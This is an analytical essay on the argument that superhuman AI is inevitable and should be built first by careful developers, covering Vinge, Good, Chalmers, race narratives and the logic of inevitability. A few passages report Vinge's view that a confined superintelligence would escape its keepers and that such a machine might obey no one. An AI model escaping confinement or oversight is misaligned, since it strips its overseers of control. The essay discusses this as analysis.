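# Is superhuman machine intelligence inevitable? The "when, not if" argument for building it first

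## The argument and where it comes from

The "when, not if" argument is a case for building superhuman machine intelligence, or superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its supporters hold that somebody will build such a machine sooner or later, and conclude that careful developers should build it before unscrupulous ones do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, made an early and blunt statement of the inevitability claim in March 1993, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity*, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He added that every advance in automation brings such a competitive edge (economic, military, even artistic) that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will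 get them first."

Vinge's forecast holds only if superhuman machine intelligence is possible, and his remark about forbidding it gives the reason for the forecast. He thought the work would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and lived in deadly fear of it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the text he prepared for the symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote of passing laws "or having customs", so he meant informal taboos as well as statutes. He gave no example of a ban that had failed in this way, so the claim rests only on the size of the advantage.

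### Singularity and intelligence explosion

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which intelligences greater than ours drive progress so fast that human forecasts stop working. He had first published the idea in *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The word appears earlier in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark does not mention thinking machines, and Vinge noted that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind.

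An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. Its successors would do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

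Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge was a little more careful about dates. He conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, but said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He based this estimate mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

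### What Vinge left open

Just before the sentence that ends in "it will", Vinge allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all" and tried to describe the world in that case. He mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, then reported a disagreement about hardware at an August 1992 workshop. Most participants expected computers to match the human brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have some very powerful computers, but none would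 ever "wake up". They would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

Fourteen years later he gave a whole talk on the possibility. In Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, people never work out how to write software that would make use of the hardware. Large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law (the steady growth in computing power) ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams. He sketched three futures that might follow: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a long and peaceful golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization falls and recovers again and again. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age.

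He still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". But the word "non-catastrophic" weakens the flat "it will" of 1993, because it admits at least one kind of defeater, meaning anything that would stop an otherwise expected development, such as a large enough nuclear war.

The failures that Vinge described have not happened. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Vinge had said the tell-tale sign of failure would be that design work like this was never automated. Some other obstacle could still turn up, but the two that Vinge described look much less likely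 than they did in 2007.

Vinge argued that humans could steer the development of superhuman intelligence. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts from small things, and that humans would start this one, so they were free to set its initial conditions. He admitted that nobody could be sure which nudge was right. He suggested putting more effort into what he called intelligence amplification, such as better interfaces, human-computer teams at chess tournaments, and the internet as a joint human and machine tool. He thought this was an easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI and had hoped to find it safer. By the end of the essay, he said only that it might give people more options and that some of the ideas were a little scary in themselves.

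Vinge did not advise careful people to build the machine first, and parts of his essay give reasons not to. He thought that nobody could keep such a machine confined, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out within a few years of its own time. He also did not trust rules built into the machine, since rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would then favor the more dangerous design. If he was right about that, a careful developer would have to give up its care to win the race. He also thought that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, in which case it may not matter much who switches it on.

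### From a forecast to a reason to build

The wish to build early is older than Vinge's essay. Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His reason was that people needed the machine, not that a rival might build it first. He later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical fragment quoted in the New Statesman (2023), Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspects that "survival" should read "extinction". He had come to share Vinge's view of competition, and it made him despair. He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

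The worry about a less responsible rival entered the argument in the replies to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called for "relinquishment" of research on self-replicating technologies such as nanobots. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that these developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil 2000, *Promise and Peril*). In Communications of the ACM, he described nanotechnology as the end result of a trend toward miniaturization that runs through all of technology, with many separate projects pursuing it. He argued that giving up a broad field would drive the work underground, where the "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have all the expertise.

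Ralph Merkle, an adviser to the Foresight Institute, argued in an interview the institute excerpted as *Merkle to ACM* that relinquishment is useless unless it is completely effective, because if 99.99 percent of people comply, the remaining 0.01 percent get the technology to themselves. This is a strong argument about anything a tiny group could build in secret. It is much weaker if the work takes resources that only a few large organizations have, because the 0.01 percent may not have them.

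Neither man was talking about superintelligence in these passages, but their reasoning is easily applied to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who recalls the remark in his newsletter Obsolete, says that people inside the AI companies go on to reason that if they do not build the technology, someone else will, and less responsibly.

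### The five premises

Set out in full, the modern argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Superhuman machine intelligence is possible.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it, whatever others decide.
3. One developer's abstaining changes only who builds it.
4. If careful developers abstain, unscrupulous ones gain a dangerous advantage.
5. Building early, rather than waiting or only preparing, is how careful developers reduce that danger.

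So careful developers should build it.

Vinge's two sentences state premise 2 and come close to stating premise 3. Kurzweil and Merkle supply premise 4. Premise 5, that building early is the remedy, has the least precedent. Good asserted something like it in 1965, for other reasons, and later withdrew it.

A person can accept the earlier premises without accepting the later ones. For example, someone convinced that superintelligence is possible and that somebody will eventually build it can still deny premise 3, that abstaining changes only the builder. Abstaining might also change the date, or how much anyone understands by then about controlling such machines. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, its arrival in 2045 after twenty years of safety research is a different prospect from its arrival in 2028. Amodei grants in a second essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field".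 If so, a leading developer that stopped would probably delay superintelligence somewhat, and premise 3 is false as it stands, though a weaker version might hold.

Someone can also accept premise 3 but doubt premise 4, the dangerous advantage. The developer who replaces the one who left might be about as scrupulous. Or the machine might obey nobody, so that its builder gains no advantage and everyone has the same problem. A person who fears the unscrupulous rival as much as anyone can still reject premise 5, arguing that treaties, defenses or a well-prepared wait would reduce the danger more. Good, for example, thought in 1998 that the machines were unstoppable but was very far from recommending them.

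A person can find every premise plausible and still have little reason to be confident in the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives each of the five premises a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. This does not settle what anyone should do, since someone who fears the rival enough might build at even lower odds.

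The step from premise 5 to the conclusion also has a gap, because the premises cover only the danger from an unscrupulous rival. The careful developer's own machine may be dangerous too. Its builders would have to solve alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) while racing their rivals. Building early is right only if it removes more danger than it adds. People who make the argument usually assume that it does when they call the developers careful.

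### Who holds it now

American frontier developers hold the whole argument, according to the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that each developer believes it must reach superhuman machine intelligence before the others because only it will deploy the technology morally, and that people make the same case for the United States against China.

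Amodei accepts a large part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he now wants the whole field to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would race only as a last resort. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes pausing now, trying very hard for a deal with China, and resuming only if that fails, "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

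Critics object to different parts of the argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts premise 1, that superintelligence is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to create such machines or even whether they can exist. Lovely denies premise 2, that someone will build whatever is possible, because he regards technology as the product of deliberate human choices. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats the claim that the machine is inevitable and that only its makers can keep everyone safe from it as a story those makers are promoting. Bengio rejects the companies' reasoning because he thinks that neither country, and none of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely.

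## What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls superhuman machine intelligence inevitable may be making any of five claims.

1. Natural necessity: the laws of nature require it, as they require the next sunrise.
2. Eventual certainty: it will happen sooner or later, given unlimited time.
3. Dated certainty: it will happen by a stated date.
4. Individual powerlessness: no single person, company or country can prevent it.
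5. Joint powerlessness: everyone acting together could not prevent it.

Whether an event is certain is a separate question from whether anyone can prevent it. A bakery that has opened at seven every morning for twenty years will almost certainly open at seven tomorrow, yet the baker could prevent that by staying in bed. A hailstorm may or may not happen, but no farmer can prevent one. People may also be able to prevent together what none of them can prevent alone. One commuter who stays home does not prevent the morning traffic jam, but there would be no jam if all the commuters stayed home. So "it will happen even if any one of us refuses" does not imply "it will happen even if all of us refuse".

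Hardly anyone in this debate needs to claim natural necessity, meaning that the laws of nature require superhuman machine intelligence to be built. Premise 1, that such intelligence is possible, requires only that those laws permit it, and no law of physics forces anyone to build it. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, lists planetary orbits, the sunrise and conservation laws as inevitable, and says that human action is not. A strict determinist will reply that human action also follows from physical law. Perhaps it does, but then so did every decision to reject a technology, so determinism doesn't help us predict whether people will build superintelligence or reject it. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that human choice has little effect on its course, is a separate claim about history.

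Premise 2, that if the machine is possible someone will build it whatever others decide, combines a forecast with a claim about power. To argue against one company or country abstaining, it is enough to show that it could not prevent the machine alone. An argument against a treaty must show that companies and countries could not prevent it even by acting together, which is much harder. Vinge's remark that forbidding a technology merely assures that someone else gets it first supports only the claim about acting alone, because it assumes a "someone else" whom the ban does not reach. He went further when he wrote that the work would continue even if every government feared the result. But governments can share a fear without acting on it together, so this still does not show that joint action would fail.

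Premise 3, that one developer's abstaining changes only who builds the machine, does not follow from that developer's inability to prevent it from being built, because the developer may still be able to delay it. Premise 5, that careful developers should build early rather than wait or only prepare, requires that the machine be expected fairly soon, since a machine expected in 2300 would give them no reason to hurry. It also requires some reason to think that joint action will fail or come too late, because a working treaty would be an alternative to building. A person can accept some of these claims without the others. Amodei, for example, calls stopping infeasible but asks the whole field to slow down, so he thinks that people acting together can change when the machine is built even if they cannot prevent it.

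### From "eventually" to "now"

Borretti mainly objects that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future, and given that much time almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. A speaker can therefore start from the plausible claim that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now and end by proposing to build superintelligent AI today. Borretti compares this to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

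The suggested fix is to write "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. If someone claimed that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, everyone could see after ten years whether the claim was right. The definition must also specify how probable something has to be to count as inevitable. People can argue about a claim like "at least 95 percent likely by 2036", which is much more modest than "inevitable" sounds.

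The arithmetic behind "sooner or later" is familiar from debates about nuclear war. In a course handout, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2012) calculated that a 1 percent risk each year comes to about 63 percent over a century. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, so the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. After 500 years it is below 1 percent. The same calculation applies to building superintelligence, since any fixed yearly chance, however small, becomes a near certainty over a long enough period.

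But the yearly chance has to stay fixed, or at least not fall too fast. Suppose it is 1 percent in each year of the first decade, half a percent in each year of the second, a quarter of a percent in the third, and so on. The total chance is 9.6 percent after ten years, 14 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty, and it never passes about 18 percent. The yearly chances add up to only 20 percent in all, and the total chance is a little lower than that sum because the event can happen for the first time only once. In general, if each year's chance is below 100 percent and the years are independent, the event is certain to happen eventually only if the yearly chances add up to infinity.

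An event can carry some risk every year without being inevitable. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* reports the argument that we should abolish nuclear weapons because even if we halved the risk of war every year, we could never get it to zero. It is true that the risk would never reach zero, but if it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance of war over all future time is just under 2 percent.

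Neither example is an estimate for superintelligence. With AI already helping to build its successors, the yearly chance is probably well above 1 percent and may be rising. At 20 percent a year, the chance of arrival within ten years is 89 percent, so people can argue that superintelligence is coming without appealing to the distant future. But these chances depend on what people do. If a treaty cut the yearly chance to 2 percent, the ten-year chance would drop to 18 percent. An 89 percent forecast based on there being no treaty is therefore a poor argument against a treaty.

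### One builder and all of them

Borretti argues that superintelligence is not 10-inevitable, since so few people can build it. Borretti counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city, though this strict count leaves out Google DeepMind. Both companies spend enormous sums and hire from the same small group of researchers. Only the United States and China are in the race. By contrast, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and North Korea managed to build them.

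This is a good argument against joint powerlessness, since a few large, visible companies are easier to stop than a thousand hidden ones. It is a weaker argument against dated certainty, because two companies with the money and the will to build something may well build it on time, just as the bakery will open tomorrow. Borretti asks about dates but answers with a fact about power, which is the kind of shift in meaning the essay warns against. The argument works better if "10-inevitable" means "certain within ten years whatever anyone does".

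The number of builders matters a great deal if each decides independently. Suppose each capable builder abstains with probability 0.9. With five builders, the chance that nobody builds is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. With fifty, it is about 0.5 percent. Each builder will very probably hold back, yet at least one of the fifty will almost certainly go ahead. Five builders who decide afresh every year for ten years have the same chance of all holding back throughout as fifty who decide once.

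These figures assume that builders decide independently, but an agreement is meant to link their decisions. Builders who have signed one face the same inspectors and penalties, and each holds back partly because the others do. Suppose an agreement has an 80 percent chance of holding, in which case all fifty builders abstain, and a 20 percent chance of collapsing, in which case each flips a coin to decide whether to build. Each builder still has a 90 percent chance of abstaining (80 percent plus half of 20 percent), but the chance that nobody builds rises from 0.5 percent to 80 percent.

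Dependence can also make it less likely that everyone abstains. If four builders abstain, the prize for the fifth may grow, which could tempt it to build. With five builders who each abstain with probability 0.9, the chance that nobody builds could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. It is 50 percent if at most one of them ever builds, tempted by the others' restraint, and 90 percent if they all make the same choice. So people who agree on the individual probabilities can still disagree about the chance that nobody builds.

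One year's events also affect the next year's odds. The Strategist makes this objection to treating nuclear war as a series of coin flips, saying that human interactions are "more like loaded dice". War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. A serious accident with an AI system might reduce the chance that anyone builds a more powerful one, and a spectacular success might raise it.

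### The Lazy Argument

The claim that it is pointless to resist superintelligence has an ancient ancestor. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum website prints in Latin and English. The philosophers' name for it was *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all in life. It runs as follows:

- If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
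- If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
- So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument does not depend on fate. It can start with "if it has always been true that you will recover" and continue as before. A person who doesn't believe in destiny can therefore still fall for it by accepting a confident forecast.

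The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not deny the third step. He attacked the words "whether or not" instead. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because wrestling requires one. Likewise, if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". The English translation calls such events "condestinate", meaning fated together. In the same way, calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering, and the patient may recover because the doctor came.

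Chrysippus contrasted these cases with simple facts, which hold whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, points out that this is a bad example, since the day depends on what Socrates does, and adds that Cicero may have mixed up his examples. Socrates will die whatever he does, but he can do a lot to change when. Borretti's remark about dying today relies on the same difference.

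The Lazy Argument relies on an ambiguity in "you will recover whether or not you call a doctor." The sentence can mean only that you will in fact recover, which follows from the forecast and can be true even if you recover because you called. It can also mean that you would recover even if you did not call. That would make the call pointless, but it does not follow from the forecast. The argument's premises are true only under the first meaning, and its conclusion follows only under the second.

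The same goes for "superintelligence is coming, so resistance is pointless". Even if the forecast is right, building the machine will still require money, chips, electricity, engineers and official permission, just as Milo needs an opponent. It might be built partly because too few people resisted, so a correct forecast would not show that resistance would have failed.

The argument would also make building pointless. A developer who thought the machine would arrive regardless could save hundreds of billions of dollars by not building it. Developers can sensibly reply that their work affects who builds the machine and how safely, even if it does not affect whether anyone does. But their opponents can similarly argue that resistance may affect when the machine arrives and under what rules, without preventing it.

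A more careful version of the claim is that resistance would fail because rivals would carry on in secret, or because no government would enforce a ban for long. These causal claims may be true, but they need evidence about rivals and governments, and calling the outcome inevitable does not supply any.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power; but something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. He had a point, since Chrysippus shows that calling the doctor can work but not that the patient was free to choose whether to call. Chrysippus's answer is still enough for practical purposes, because a patient who does not know what is fated has good reason to call the doctor.

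### When the belief is one of the causes

Predictions about people can affect what happens, unlike predictions of when Halley's comet will return. Merton (1948), a sociologist at Columbia University, illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a story about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent and well run, but a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, the lines frighten more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true.

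Another of Merton's examples is closer to the subject of this report. Two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Merton warned that people who make such predictions will later cite the outcome as evidence of their foresight. By the same reasoning, if someone builds superintelligence in 2030, that will not show that it was inevitable in 2020.

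Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. If superintelligence would arrive on the same day whatever anyone said, talk of inevitability is not self-fulfilling. If the talk attracts money and discourages regulation, it may bring the date forward, and a prediction of early arrival is then partly self-fulfilling even though the machine would have come eventually. A third possibility is that nobody would ever build it without the talk. The second possibility is much easier to believe than the third, though critics of the industry sometimes write as if the third were true.

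A prophecy can also prevent the event it predicts, because people hear it and change their behavior. Merton mentions this in a footnote and calls it the "suicidal prophecy". A convincing forecast that superhuman machines are inevitable might frighten governments into preventing them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) notes that the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of predictions on events the "Oedipus effect". The name refers to the story in Chrysippus's example. Laius heard that his son would kill him and had the baby abandoned, which is why Oedipus did not recognize his father when they met.

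Borretti describes how the belief might affect the people closest to AI. An executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming soon concludes that his company must build it first, however badly the current systems behave. A safety researcher who is equally sure looks for a way to make it go well, and never asks what to do if there is no such way. Borretti thinks this is rational given the belief, because it makes sense to keep hoping that the problem is soluble when the only alternative is certain death. The mistake is to treat the probability as 100 percent. Someone who takes that number literally cannot be swayed by any evidence, because the standard rule for revising probabilities never lowers a probability of exactly 100 percent.

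Borretti relies on a general impression of what people say and what safety organizations put on their websites. There are clear exceptions, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on the danger of superintelligence. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), MIRI calls for a coordinated international response to halt or strictly regulate development in its statement of the problem.

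### What studies of inevitability talk can show

O'Sullivan makes the fullest case that calling superintelligence inevitable helps bring it about. He calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put in money because superintelligence seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research are then left short of money and people. In his view, the future narrows to match the prediction because the prediction "commanded resources", whether or not it was accurate.

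All three are plausible, and the first is close to obvious, since people invest in what they expect to succeed. But O'Sullivan's essay doesn't measure how much investment came from the talk and how much from products that worked. He also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. That record is a fair reason to distrust forecasters, but it is weak evidence about how close the machine is now, because we would expect a run of premature forecasts before a correct one.

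In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) analyzes two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text includes, leaves out and takes for granted, and finds four habits in both essays. Each author disclaims the role of prophet and then makes sweeping prophecies. Each also presents AI as the next step in a long historical progression, admits risks without tempering his optimism, and describes a future that seems to require companies like his own.

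The case for the second habit, the one about inevitability, is uneven. Barkett argues that Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" leaves out everyone who chose to fund it and everything else they might have funded, which seems right. Barkett also says that Altman's "path to the Intelligence Age" implies a destination that exists before anyone chooses to go there. But Altman says that compute, energy and "human will" pave the path, so he leaves some room for choice. In the key passage from Amodei, he says that humanity was already headed toward the rule of law and democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a hedged claim about political values, in which AI only speeds things up, so it gives little support to the view that Amodei presents superintelligence itself as inevitable.

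Barkett acknowledges that the method can show how the essays work as texts but not whether readers believed them or acted differently as a result. Barkett also grants that the similarity between essays from two competing companies might partly reflect imitation or shared commercial pressure.

Oldenburg and Papyshev use the same kind of method on three manifestos: MIRI's, the investor Marc Andreessen's in favor of faster technological progress, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They write that all three camps present the path of AI as predetermined. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the texts, since MIRI asks for a halt and DAIR wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems. MIRI regards disaster as close to certain if someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, which is quite different from saying that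 someone will build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also report earlier work by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable, so companies with something to sell are not the only ones that do this. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that governments then get locked in, because they need returns on their investments and have promises to fulfill.

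Talk of a race is closely related to talk of inevitability, because it leads each side to expect that the other will build the machine regardless. In a short conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) reasoned about the possible dangers of both the race narrative and a real race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also observed that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement of its ambitions and competition between companies for a small pool of researchers. If so, the race and the talk partly cause each other.

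Ó hÉigeartaigh later worked with several co-authors on a history of the narrative, and one of them presented much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which follows the narrative through advertisements, hearings and lobbying. The article reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that opposed a California bill on safety testing and warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the federal government's AI plan mention China more than thirty times.

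This is better evidence of influence than a close reading of essays, because it shows people with a stake in the outcome using the argument on officials who then made decisions. But it does not separate the effect of the argument from the effect of events. China published an ambitious AI plan in 2017, and Chinese companies released strong models, so Washington might have done much the same with less lobbying.

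The article's most direct evidence that the narrative could fulfill itself is a remark at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it describes the right mechanism, in which one side's talk of a race weakens those on the other side who would rather not have one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a bolder and more general claim from a Cambridge University collection, that talk of a race is powerful mainly because it can bring about the race it describes, whether or not the description is accurate.

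Merton's article contains a better test. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. Many Black workers, shut out of the unions and out of work, did take jobs from employers facing strikes, and the unionists saw this as proof. But Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, which is good evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. None of the work on AI has a comparison like this. Researchers could run a partial test by showing randomly chosen people a text that calls superintelligence inevitable and asking whether they still support regulating it, though what people say in a survey may differ from how they vote or what careers they choose.

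### Interested speakers

O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is not whether human-level AI is coming, but who benefits from making people believe it is. Knowing who benefits does not tell us whether it is coming, because a prediction can be correct even when the person making it gains from being believed.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, separates the two questions better than most. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He concludes that the industry should not design its own regulation. That conclusion follows from the conflict of interest, whatever one thinks about the future of AI. Karpf's other claim, that nothing about that future is inevitable, needs separate support.

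A speaker's motive does affect how much weight his word deserves. If an executive would call superintelligence inevitable whether or not it was, his saying so is no evidence either way and should make listeners neither more nor less confident. Motive matters most when a claim rests on private information, such as results from a model the company has not released, and this is a good reason to want outsiders to check those results. It hardly matters when the argument is public. The calculation about fifty independent builders is correct no matter who presents it, and so is the objection that agreements make the builders less independent. Some people who thought the machines unstoppable, including Good, also did not stand to gain from saying so.

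The speaker's position also matters when he is one of the few people who could build the machine. When the head of a frontier developer predicts that someone will build superintelligence within five years, he is partly reporting his own company's plans. The prediction may be very reliable, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would arrive even if he and others like him chose not to build it.

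## Whether superhuman machine intelligence is possible

Premise 1, that superhuman machine intelligence is possible, is the least demanding of the five premises, because it can be true even if nobody ever builds the machine. "Possible" should mean that people could build a superhuman machine with resources they could realistically get. Consistency with the laws of physics is too weak a standard, because a machine that used more energy than the sun puts out might meet it, and nobody would need to plan for such a machine.

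### Chalmers's argument

The best-known philosophical argument that they could comes from David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

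1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, before too long. He qualified every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

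The words "absent defeaters" make this a claim about ability rather than a forecast. Chalmers assumed that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and meet no unfavorable circumstances. He uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps people from using an ability they have. Without defeaters, "there will be AI" therefore means little more than "people will be able to build AI". His argument supports premise 1. Quoting it in support of premise 2, that someone will build the machine whatever others decide, ignores the qualification.

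Chalmers gave two arguments for the first step. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior. An emulated brain would be human-level AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

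Both arguments make a stronger case that human-level AI is possible in principle than that it is achievable in practice. Physicists may be able to simulate any physical process as closely as they like, but simulating a whole brain that closely could take far more computing power than anyone will ever have. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines a different weakness in the evolutionary argument. Any creatures intelligent enough to wonder about evolution will find that it produced intelligence on their planet, even if that took extreme luck and almost never happened on other planets with life. Chalmers allowed that evolution may have needed such luck and that some nonphysical process may drive the brain, but he thought the evidence was against both.

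For the second step, he argued that people will probably reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, since a better emulation of an average brain only reproduces that brain more accurately. It would be a strange coincidence if humans happened to sit at the upper limit of intelligence, because the limits on a human brain, which runs on about twenty watts and has to fit through a birth canal, don't apply to a data center.

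The third step is a tidier version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than its creator is smarter by an amount δ. If each machine can build another that is smarter by at least δ, then by mathematical induction there is an endless series of smarter machines, which eventually includes AI++. This depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

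In an article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had given a talk on this argument without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but its definitions assume that intelligence is a single quantity measurable in any system. Chalmers also offered a version of the argument without that assumption. It needs only some ability G, such as programming, that machines can use to build machines with more of G, and some ability H that people care about and that rises with G. For example, if each generation of machines can build machines that program better than it does, and scientific reasoning improves along with programming, then scientific reasoning will take off too.

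### Which obstacles are matters of choice

Chalmers listed what could go wrong, and his list mixes limits on what people can do with reasons why they might not do it.

| Obstacle | What would happen | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, people cannot design anything smarter than themselves, or each improvement leads to a smaller one | Possibility |
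| Correlation | Machines keep getting better at design but not at the other things people care about | Possibility |
| Situational defeater: resources | Energy, chips or money run out | Mostly possibility |
| Situational defeater: disaster | A war or an accident ends technological progress | Events, some of which people can prevent |
| Motivational defeater: disinclination | People, or the machines themselves, do not want to build anything smarter | Choice |
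| Motivational defeater: active prevention | Governments stop the work by legal, financial or military means | Choice |

Some resource limits would make superhuman machine intelligence impossible, while others are limits people choose. If the machine needs more electricity than the world can generate, it is impossible for practical purposes. If the world could generate enough but voters won't allow it, not building the machine is their choice.

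Chalmers found it plausible that people could build superintelligence. He thought that if they never did, the most likely reason would be a "motivational defeater", meaning that someone had decided against it. He doubted that people could prevent it indefinitely.

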